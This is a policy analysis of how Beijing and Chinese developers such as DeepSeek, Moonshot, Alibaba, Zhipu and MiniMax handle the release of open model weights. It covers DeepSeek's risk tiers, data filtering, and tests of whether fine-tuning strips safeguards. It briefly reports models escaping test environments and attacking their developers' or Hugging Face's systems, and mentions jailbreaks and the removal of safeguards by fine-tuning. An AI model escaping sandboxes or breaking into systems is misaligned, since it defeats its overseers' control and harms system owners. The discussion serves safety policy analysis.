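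It is less clear how the ban on malicious-code technology would apply to a general model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can both help with exploits, but so can any good coding model. If officials counted such models as malicious-code technology, automatic licensing would not help, since it covers only restricted items. A post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the broadcaster CCTV, suggests that officials take a narrower view. The account wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them overseas. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

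One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is in force, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner or license it for use abroad. The main items on the registration form are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. A free public download has no single recipient and no price, so the form was evidently not designed for releases of model weights. It also gives officials no test results for judging a model's safeguards. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while this requirement was in force.

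### Settled tiers or an open question

Analysts disagree about what policy these signals point to. Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argued in August 2026 that Beijing is converging on "tiered governance". Under this approach, companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

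At a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would file with a regulator, developers of frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, has proposed a "negative list" that would bar the release of weights if people could use them to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in systems. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience.

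Cheung and Wang acknowledge that the system has not reached legislation and is still being discussed by legal scholars and in party media. This weakens the argument, because Chinese academics have debated AI laws for years, and Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that many of these debates seemed to have little influence on policy.

Webster, a Stanford researcher, thinks officials have not yet decided how to balance openness and control. He expects them to curb releases only when risks they cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational gains. Open models put Chinese technology into foreign products, attract investors and talent to startups, and undercut expensive American rivals. Cheung and Wang add that published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to leading models. DeepSeek's founder has told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power, so help from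 outside developers is valuable.

However, Webster thinks it entirely possible that the risk of cyberattacks will lead Beijing to favour control, and that biological or chemical risks could also make it reconsider. A Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found long-standing flaws in widely used software, could put Chinese systems at risk. If criminals used it to cause a disaster abroad, China might face the kind of blame it received over Covid. But he notes that officials already consider China vulnerable to foreign hackers, and that an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. It is therefore hard to say how capable a model would have to be before officials acted. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026), is more inclined to expect China to conclude that some models are too dangerous to release, as the United States did about Mythos.

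Chinese officials may also be counting on an incident happening in the United States first. Webster put the Chinese lag at roughly six months, enough time to see an American incident and hold back the next Chinese release. By Raschka's measure, the lag had fallen to about three months by December. The two measures differ, but a shorter lag leaves officials less time to learn from what happens in the United States.

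The export draft came out after both articles and partly supports each. Its division of technology into free, restricted and banned categories resembles Chen Bing's tiers, which supports the Jamestown reading. But those tiers depended on a security assessment for frontier models, which the draft replaces with an automatic licence for anything a company open-sources. The draft classifies models largely by their training data and uses, and apart from malicious code it barely addresses what a downloaded model could help someone do. On open weights, the evidence is still closer to Webster's description.

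### Why officials do not seem to fear political misuse

Webster doubts the common prediction that open models will eventually alarm the Communist Party because dissidents could run them without censorship. His reasons concern the Chinese internet more than the models.

Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use domestic platforms, which verify identities. A dissident could write a thousand leaflets with an uncensored model, but would then have to post them through accounts that the police can trace. Posts there are also closely monitored, whether a person or a model wrote them. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, which few private critics of the government own. Webster also mentions the political training in the released weights, but his argument would hold without it.

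The point about hardware is the weakest of the three. Chinese developers also publish models small enough to run on a laptop or phone, and these can write a leaflet or summarise a banned book. Someone who reads the answers at home leaves no trace on a monitored platform. Control of the platforms limits how far that person can spread the material, but it cannot stop them from learning from it. Officials may tolerate this because few people do it, as they have long tolerated some private use of tools that bypass the national firewall.

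Beijing's conduct so far fits Webster's account. Perplexity published a version of R1 with the censorship removed in February 2025, and Beijing has since let DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu release much stronger weights.

### What this means for tamper resistance

A regulator in this position would gain little from political controls that survive tampering with a model's weights. If a company in Shanghai downloads a model, strips out its political training and offers it to the public, the CAC can take the service offline. If a student does the same on a home computer, the result stays largely on that computer. If an American company does it, most of the users are foreigners, whom the rules on generative AI services were not written to protect.

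China probably has an interest in how its models describe Taiwan or Xinjiang to foreign readers, and some of the official phrasing has persisted in models that others built on Chinese weights. But the official documents contain no request that developers make that phrasing hard to remove, and a foreign company that disliked it could choose another model. Cheung and Wang cite a Chinese law professor who hopes that open models will lead other countries to accept Chinese technical standards. Popularity serves that aim better than political phrasing that users cannot remove.

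Control of the domestic internet gives officials much less protection against cyberattacks and weapons than against political speech. Someone in another country can alter a Chinese model, run it on rented machines and attack a hospital in Chengdu without opening an account on a Chinese platform. A safeguard in the weights might be the only Chinese control that could hinder that attacker. Beijing therefore has a stronger interest in durable safeguards against misuse than in durable political controls, yet its binding tests concentrate on political content. The old concern about speech does not give developers a reason to build tamper resistance, so the incentive would have to come from a new concern about misuse.

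### The tools available to Beijing

| Tool | Effect on tampering | Closest official text |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a release | Nobody outside gets the weights, but earlier models stay available | Draft catalogue bans some exports, including models trained on core data |
| Review before release | Depends on whether reviewers test altered copies | Draft catalogue requires licences for restricted technology, automatic for open-source releases |
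| Required data filtering | Slows the recovery of missing knowledge | Framework 2.0 recommends it for weapons data; not binding |
| Tampering test in the standard | Measures the weakness directly | Framework 3.0 describes the weakness; the standard has no such test |

**Blocking a release** is the surest tool for a single dangerous model. Beijing would give up less than under a general ban, because foreign customers could still pay to use the model through an API. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes API access as outside the proposed controls. The state would also keep one of the main benefits that Cheung and Wang identify, because a developer could privately give banks, ministries and the armed forces the weights to run offline on confidential data. Keeping published weights inside China would be much harder, since one leaked copy would end the restriction.

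A review before release would let officials judge each model individually. The workload should be manageable, because only a handful of Chinese models a year are near the frontier and the CAC already processes hundreds of services. The review would need specialists in pathogens and exploits as well as in political content, and they would have to decide what counts as a pass. DeepSeek announced on 3 December that it would approve weights separately from hosted services, but that is the company's own policy.

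**Required filtering** fits most easily into the existing system. Regulators could add weapons knowledge to the national standard's list of risks, and developers would then have to sample and screen for it as they do for political content. Webster mentions keeping key information out of training data as an alternative to a ban. But the standard's current thresholds would be too loose for this purpose. Filtering also works poorly against cyber misuse, which recent official texts have given the most attention, because writing exploits is so similar to ordinary programming.

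A tampering test would require the fewest assumptions about how developers build their safeguards. A tester would ask the model a set of misuse questions, fine-tune a copy within a fixed budget, then ask the copy the same questions and record how many more it answered. The developer could run the test first, followed by outside checks and official spot checks, as in the assessment system that the framework's drafters described in September.

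The national standard applies to generative AI services, so if regulators added the test, they would have to extend the requirement to the files that developers release. Setting a pass mark would be harder. In *TamperBench*, the most effective attack succeeded against all 21 models tested, so a strict limit today could amount to a ban on open weights. Requiring developers to publish their results would avoid that and let customers and regulators compare DeepSeek's safeguards with Zhipu's before anyone sets a limit.

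## Whether these developers would adopt tamper resistance

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. A day later the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), though readers had saved copies. It is unclear whether DeepSeek withdrew the policy or only took down the file. Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are not known to have made a comparable commitment to safeguards that last after release.

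### What DeepSeek's policy requires

The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make very important decisions. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists self-replication, deception and power-seeking among the behaviours that count as loss of control.

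China's national standard tests for almost none of this. But DeepSeek's four risks closely match those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, though the code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy therefore seems more likely to have come from foreign rules and safety research than from the content-security tests.

DeepSeek assesses weights and hosted services separately. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested in all four areas without the service's filters. Evaluators examine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

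The results put the model in one of three tiers for each risk, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, with priority to those that still work after release; a test without filters; consideration of a staged release; committee approval |
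| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis must find a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; committee approval |

A red-line analysis compares the model with limits that it should never cross. DeepSeek takes five of these limits from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each depends on where the model runs, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check a decision to release an L3 model.

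The approving body is DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee, which has at least seven members from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts but does not have to. The teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases, but the committee includes staff from the model and product teams, who have an interest in seeing their work published. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

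### Whether the policy requires tests on altered weights

The L2 condition on safeguards comes closest to requiring tamper resistance. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek must prioritize measures that remain effective after release. Filters on the company's own servers do not qualify, so it has to build such measures into the model through training.

But "effective after release" could mean only that the download includes the safeguard, in which case ordinary refusal training qualifies. If it means that the safeguard must keep working after someone alters the weights, refusal training does not meet the condition. The condition also only sets a priority, so DeepSeek could still publish a model with easily removed safeguards if it had no better ones.

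No published account of the policy mentions a test on altered weights. DeepSeek's test without filters shows how an unaltered copy behaves on someone else's machine. If that copy refused 90% of requests for exploits, and a day of fine-tuning cut the rate to 5%, the test would record only the 90%.

The policy's attention to a model's tendencies widens this gap. DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that can but shows no tendency to. That makes sense for a hosted model, whose weights users cannot change. In a downloaded model, the tendency is much easier to change than the ability, so an evaluator who gives credit for good behaviour will underestimate the risk. A tampering test would measure what the model can still do after someone has removed that good behaviour.

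Other parts of the policy could produce more durable protection. DeepSeek commits to filtering its training data as well as training the model to behave safely. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The removal method would matter, since the effects of data filtering have usually lasted longer than those of unlearning.

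DeepSeek also plans to cover the four risks in its licences and terms of use. It has mostly used the permissive MIT licence for its weights, so it would need to add terms or choose another licence. Such terms might influence a company that could be sued, but they would do little to stop a criminal.

### The tier rule over three releases

L1 depends on the strongest open-weight model available at the time, regardless of who made it or how well its safeguards work. The example below uses invented scores for cyberattack ability to show what happens as other companies publish their models. At the start, the strongest open-weight model scores 50 and the best closed model scores 80.

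| Release | Score | Strongest open-weight model beforehand | Result under DeepSeek's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model A | 55 | 50 | L2 |
| A rival's model B, with no lasting safeguards | 68 | 55 | DeepSeek's rule does not apply |
| DeepSeek's model C | 66 | 68 | L1 |

DeepSeek can publish model A only after a red-line analysis and committee approval, and it must prioritize lasting safeguards. Model C is 11 points more capable but does not have to meet these requirements, because the rival's release has raised the baseline to 68. DeepSeek's own releases also raise the baseline. If model B had not been released, model C would have been L2.

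The L3 boundary also moves as the best closed model improves. If that model's score rises from 80 to 90, a DeepSeek model that scores 85 drops from L3 to L2 without any change to its weights.

One reasonable argument for a moving baseline is that an attacker has little need for the slightly weaker model C once anyone can download model B, so DeepSeek would lose customers and protect few people by holding C back. But C might be cheaper to run, or better at one stage of an attack, even if its overall score is lower. If every developer used the same argument, the strongest open-weight model could also become steadily more dangerous while most releases went through the ordinary assessment.

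DeepSeek's policy contains a possible remedy, since 程 reports that it requires risk estimates to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The company could use the cumulative figure to hold back a model like C, but L1 does not trigger the red-line analysis, where that figure would probably matter most. Fixing the baseline at the level of a particular model on a particular date would be simpler, but it would leave DeepSeek with stricter rules than its rivals.

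V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been rated L1 for each of the four risks, because Concordia AI found the model's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best open-weight models. At that level, the policy would not have required lasting safeguards, even though jailbreaks defeated much of the model's protection.

### What the other developers have done

Moonshot has changed a published model's training to limit misuse. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. It kept general coding material. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

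K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the measures slowed the growth of its cyber ability without reversing it. Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the aim is looser than DeepSeek's L2 rule, because Moonshot could release a model far more capable than any other open-weight model as long as a closed model was better.

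Moonshot is well placed to run a tampering test because it already has a version to compare with. It could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on the kind of material it removed and record how much training it takes to get from 81.0% to 90.5%. If that took only a few hundred steps, the filtering would delay tampering only briefly.

Moonshot's licensing has so far promoted its brand more than safety. The modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial products to display the model's name, but it does not require anyone who alters the weights to keep the safeguards.

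**Alibaba** kept its Qwen 3.6 flagship closed, published the weights of its Qwen3.8-Max flagship in August 2026, and then kept its Qwen4-Max flagship closed. It has continued to publish smaller models. On 4 December, a headline alongside TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) announced that Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B.

Guancha (观察者网) reports that Alibaba and Tencent have both announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, to limit the risks of releasing weights. Alibaba's data filtering for Qwen4-Max would do more against tampering if the company also trained the models it publishes on the filtered data.

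Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu did not publish a framework by that deadline.

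Zhipu has nevertheless continued to publish capable models, and it has not said publicly what would count as the "responsible" release it promised for GLM-5.4's weights. DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, has now described its release conditions in more detail than Zhipu.

Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new flagship, M4, and will provide them separately to selected research institutions in China. During testing, M4 broke published encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken. It also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and combined several flaws to escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems.

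None of these five companies is known to have published a tampering test or a model designed to resist tampering. Moonshot's and Alibaba's data filtering might provide some resistance, but neither company has released measurements of it. At least one of the five, DeepSeek, is aware of the problem and has warned that fine-tuning can undo a model's protections.

### Reasons to adopt tamper resistance

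Avoiding a state ban is probably these developers' strongest reason to adopt tamper resistance. Webster considers Beijing's position on open weights unsettled, so a developer could give officials a reason to allow its releases by showing that its safeguards survived serious attempts to remove them. Meinhardt and colleagues also caution that government support for open-weight development may not continue, which makes official goodwill more valuable.

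But if criminals used one company's poorly protected model in a major attack, officials might restrict weights from every developer, including those with strong safeguards. Moonshot would pay the full cost of hardening Kimi, while other developers would share the benefit of avoiding a ban. A common requirement would deal with this better than voluntary action, since no company could save money by doing less.

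Foreign buyers mostly have priorities other than tamper resistance. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, describes Chinese models as attractive because they are a cheaper, open alternative to American ones. A bank that downloads Qwen wants it to behave well with the bank's customers, and can add filters to make sure it does. Tamper resistance mainly protects third parties from other people who have downloaded the same model, so the bank has little reason to pay more for it.

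Buyers in regulated industries may be an exception. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* suggests that organisations subject to the EU's AI Act may have to test DeepSeek's models themselves before using them for high-risk purposes. Published results from a tampering test would save them some of that work. European law also places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold there, including open-weight ones. Those duties could eventually matter more to DeepSeek than its customers' demands.

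A developer's **reputation** could suffer badly after an incident. If investigators traced an attack on a hospital to an altered copy of GLM, the news would name Zhipu even if Zhipu had no part in the alteration. But they might never trace it, because a copy running on a rented machine leaves no record with the developer, and attackers can rename it or combine it with other models.

The best-known recent case helped Zhipu's reputation. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain the breach, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) cites the case to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. A version of GLM-5.2 with much less knowledge of attacks might have been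 less useful to the defenders, so a developer that hopes for this kind of publicity has a reason to leave that knowledge in its models.

Liability currently gives Chinese developers little reason to adopt tamper resistance. On the narrow reading, the Interim Measures do not cover downloads. The MIT licence disclaims the developer's liability, and a victim would have to show which model the attacker used and that the developer was to blame rather than the person who altered it. Testing for tampering could even increase the legal risk. If a company found that its safeguards failed after 200 steps of fine-tuning and released the model anyway, a court might treat the result as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

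### Reasons against

Hardening takes engineers, experts and computing power that a company could use to build a better model. The resources needed depend heavily on the method, and filtering data takes far less computing power than training against simulated tampering.

A hardened model may also lose useful abilities. Moonshot's 9.5-point reduction is a success if the test measures what criminals can do, but a security company that pays for Kimi would see it as a loss. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, presents the popularity of Chinese open models as a sign that developer-controlled safeguards have limits. A developer that removed too many useful abilities would risk losing users to competitors that had removed fewer.

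Some safeguards interfere with customisation more than others. If a safeguard resists all fine-tuning, a drug company will struggle to teach the model the company's terminology. Filtering training data avoids most of this problem because the model can still learn new subjects, including the filtered one if the user has the data. Developers that depend on customisation therefore have reason to prefer filtering, at least for dangers other than cyberattacks.

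No Chinese rule in force requires tamper resistance, and uncertainty about how well the methods work makes voluntary adoption harder to justify. A manager who proposed delaying a flagship model by a month to add a safeguard would have to defend the delay even though an attacker might defeat the safeguard in an afternoon. A tampering test is easier to justify because it costs little and produces useful information even if the safeguard fails.

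### A cost comparison with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects $200 million in sales connected with a new flagship model, and that a ban on its releases or a serious incident would cost it $300 million. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary refusals, publish them with filtered training data and a tampering test, or offer the model only through its API.

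| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Ordinary refusals | Filtering and tampering test | API only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Lost sales | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Chance of a costly ban or incident | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Expected loss from it | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| **Total cost** | **15** | **22** | **13** |

In this example, the API is the cheapest choice and hardening is the most expensive. Hardening lowers the chance of a ban or incident only from 5% to 3%, because another company's model might still cause one. The chance is lowest for the API, since a ban on publishing weights would do little harm to a company that does not publish them.

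If a ban or incident cost $650 million, hardening and ordinary refusals would each cost $32.5 million, while withholding the weights and relying on the API would cost $16.5 million. Hardening is the best choice only if withholding the weights is also expensive. If the potential loss were $1 billion and withholding the weights meant $40 million in lost sales, hardening would cost $43 million and either alternative would cost $50 million.

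The comparison counts harm to people who are not customers, such as a hospital's losses from an attack, only to the extent that the developer is punished, sued or loses business as a result. Hardening could therefore be worth the money for society even when it is far from worthwhile for the company.

Alibaba probably resembles the first example, since it earns money from its cloud and can withhold a flagship while offering smaller models for download. DeepSeek's reputation depends more on open weights, and it restated its commitment to them when the policy began. If Beijing's demands became stricter, DeepSeek would have more reason than Alibaba to look for a safeguard that let it keep publishing weights.

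### Withholding or delaying weights instead

Recent decisions mostly fit the view that developers will restrict releases before they make them resistant to tampering. Alibaba closed its flagship again, Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 without weights, and MiniMax kept some capabilities out of its public version. DeepSeek's policy would keep most L3 models off the download sites. Ma, writing in the state-run Global Times, presents such delays as responsible conduct, so officials will probably approve of them.

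Moonshot, the clearest counterexample, changed the training of its flagship and then published the weights less than two weeks after launch. DeepSeek also published its October model under the MIT licence. Both companies are still willing to release strong models, and Moonshot accepted some loss of ability to do so.

Safety may not be the main reason for withholding weights, either. A closed flagship model brings paying customers to Alibaba's cloud whether or not it would help an attacker. Alibaba's flagship went from closed to open and back to closed within a few generations, which does not match a steady rise in danger. A short delay before releasing weights can also be commercial, because customers who want the newest model have to pay for the API until then. A safety explanation would be more convincing if the developer announced in advance which tests the model had to pass before release,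 and published the results.

Under DeepSeek's rule, a company can delay a model's release instead of hardening it. If the company holds back an L2 model for a few months, a rival may publish something stronger, which would make the delayed model L1. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed ones, so an L3 model might also drop a tier fairly soon. The delay would not make the weights any harder to alter.

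The delay could still be useful, because software makers could use a hosted version to find and fix flaws before attackers got the weights. It would help less with biological weapons, since a few months is rarely enough to develop a vaccine or change how laboratories control dangerous materials.

Withholding the weights is the surest protection against tampering as long as they stay private, but the company has to guard them against theft, as DeepSeek's policy recognises. Withholding them also removes the advantages of local use. A clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside server would have to keep using an older model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

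MiniMax's approach is meant to keep those advantages, but it makes tamper resistance more important. Anyone who downloads the public M4 knows that researchers elsewhere have a more capable version. If MiniMax only trained the public model to suppress the restricted capabilities, modest fine-tuning might bring them back, and limiting the full version to selected institutions would protect very little.
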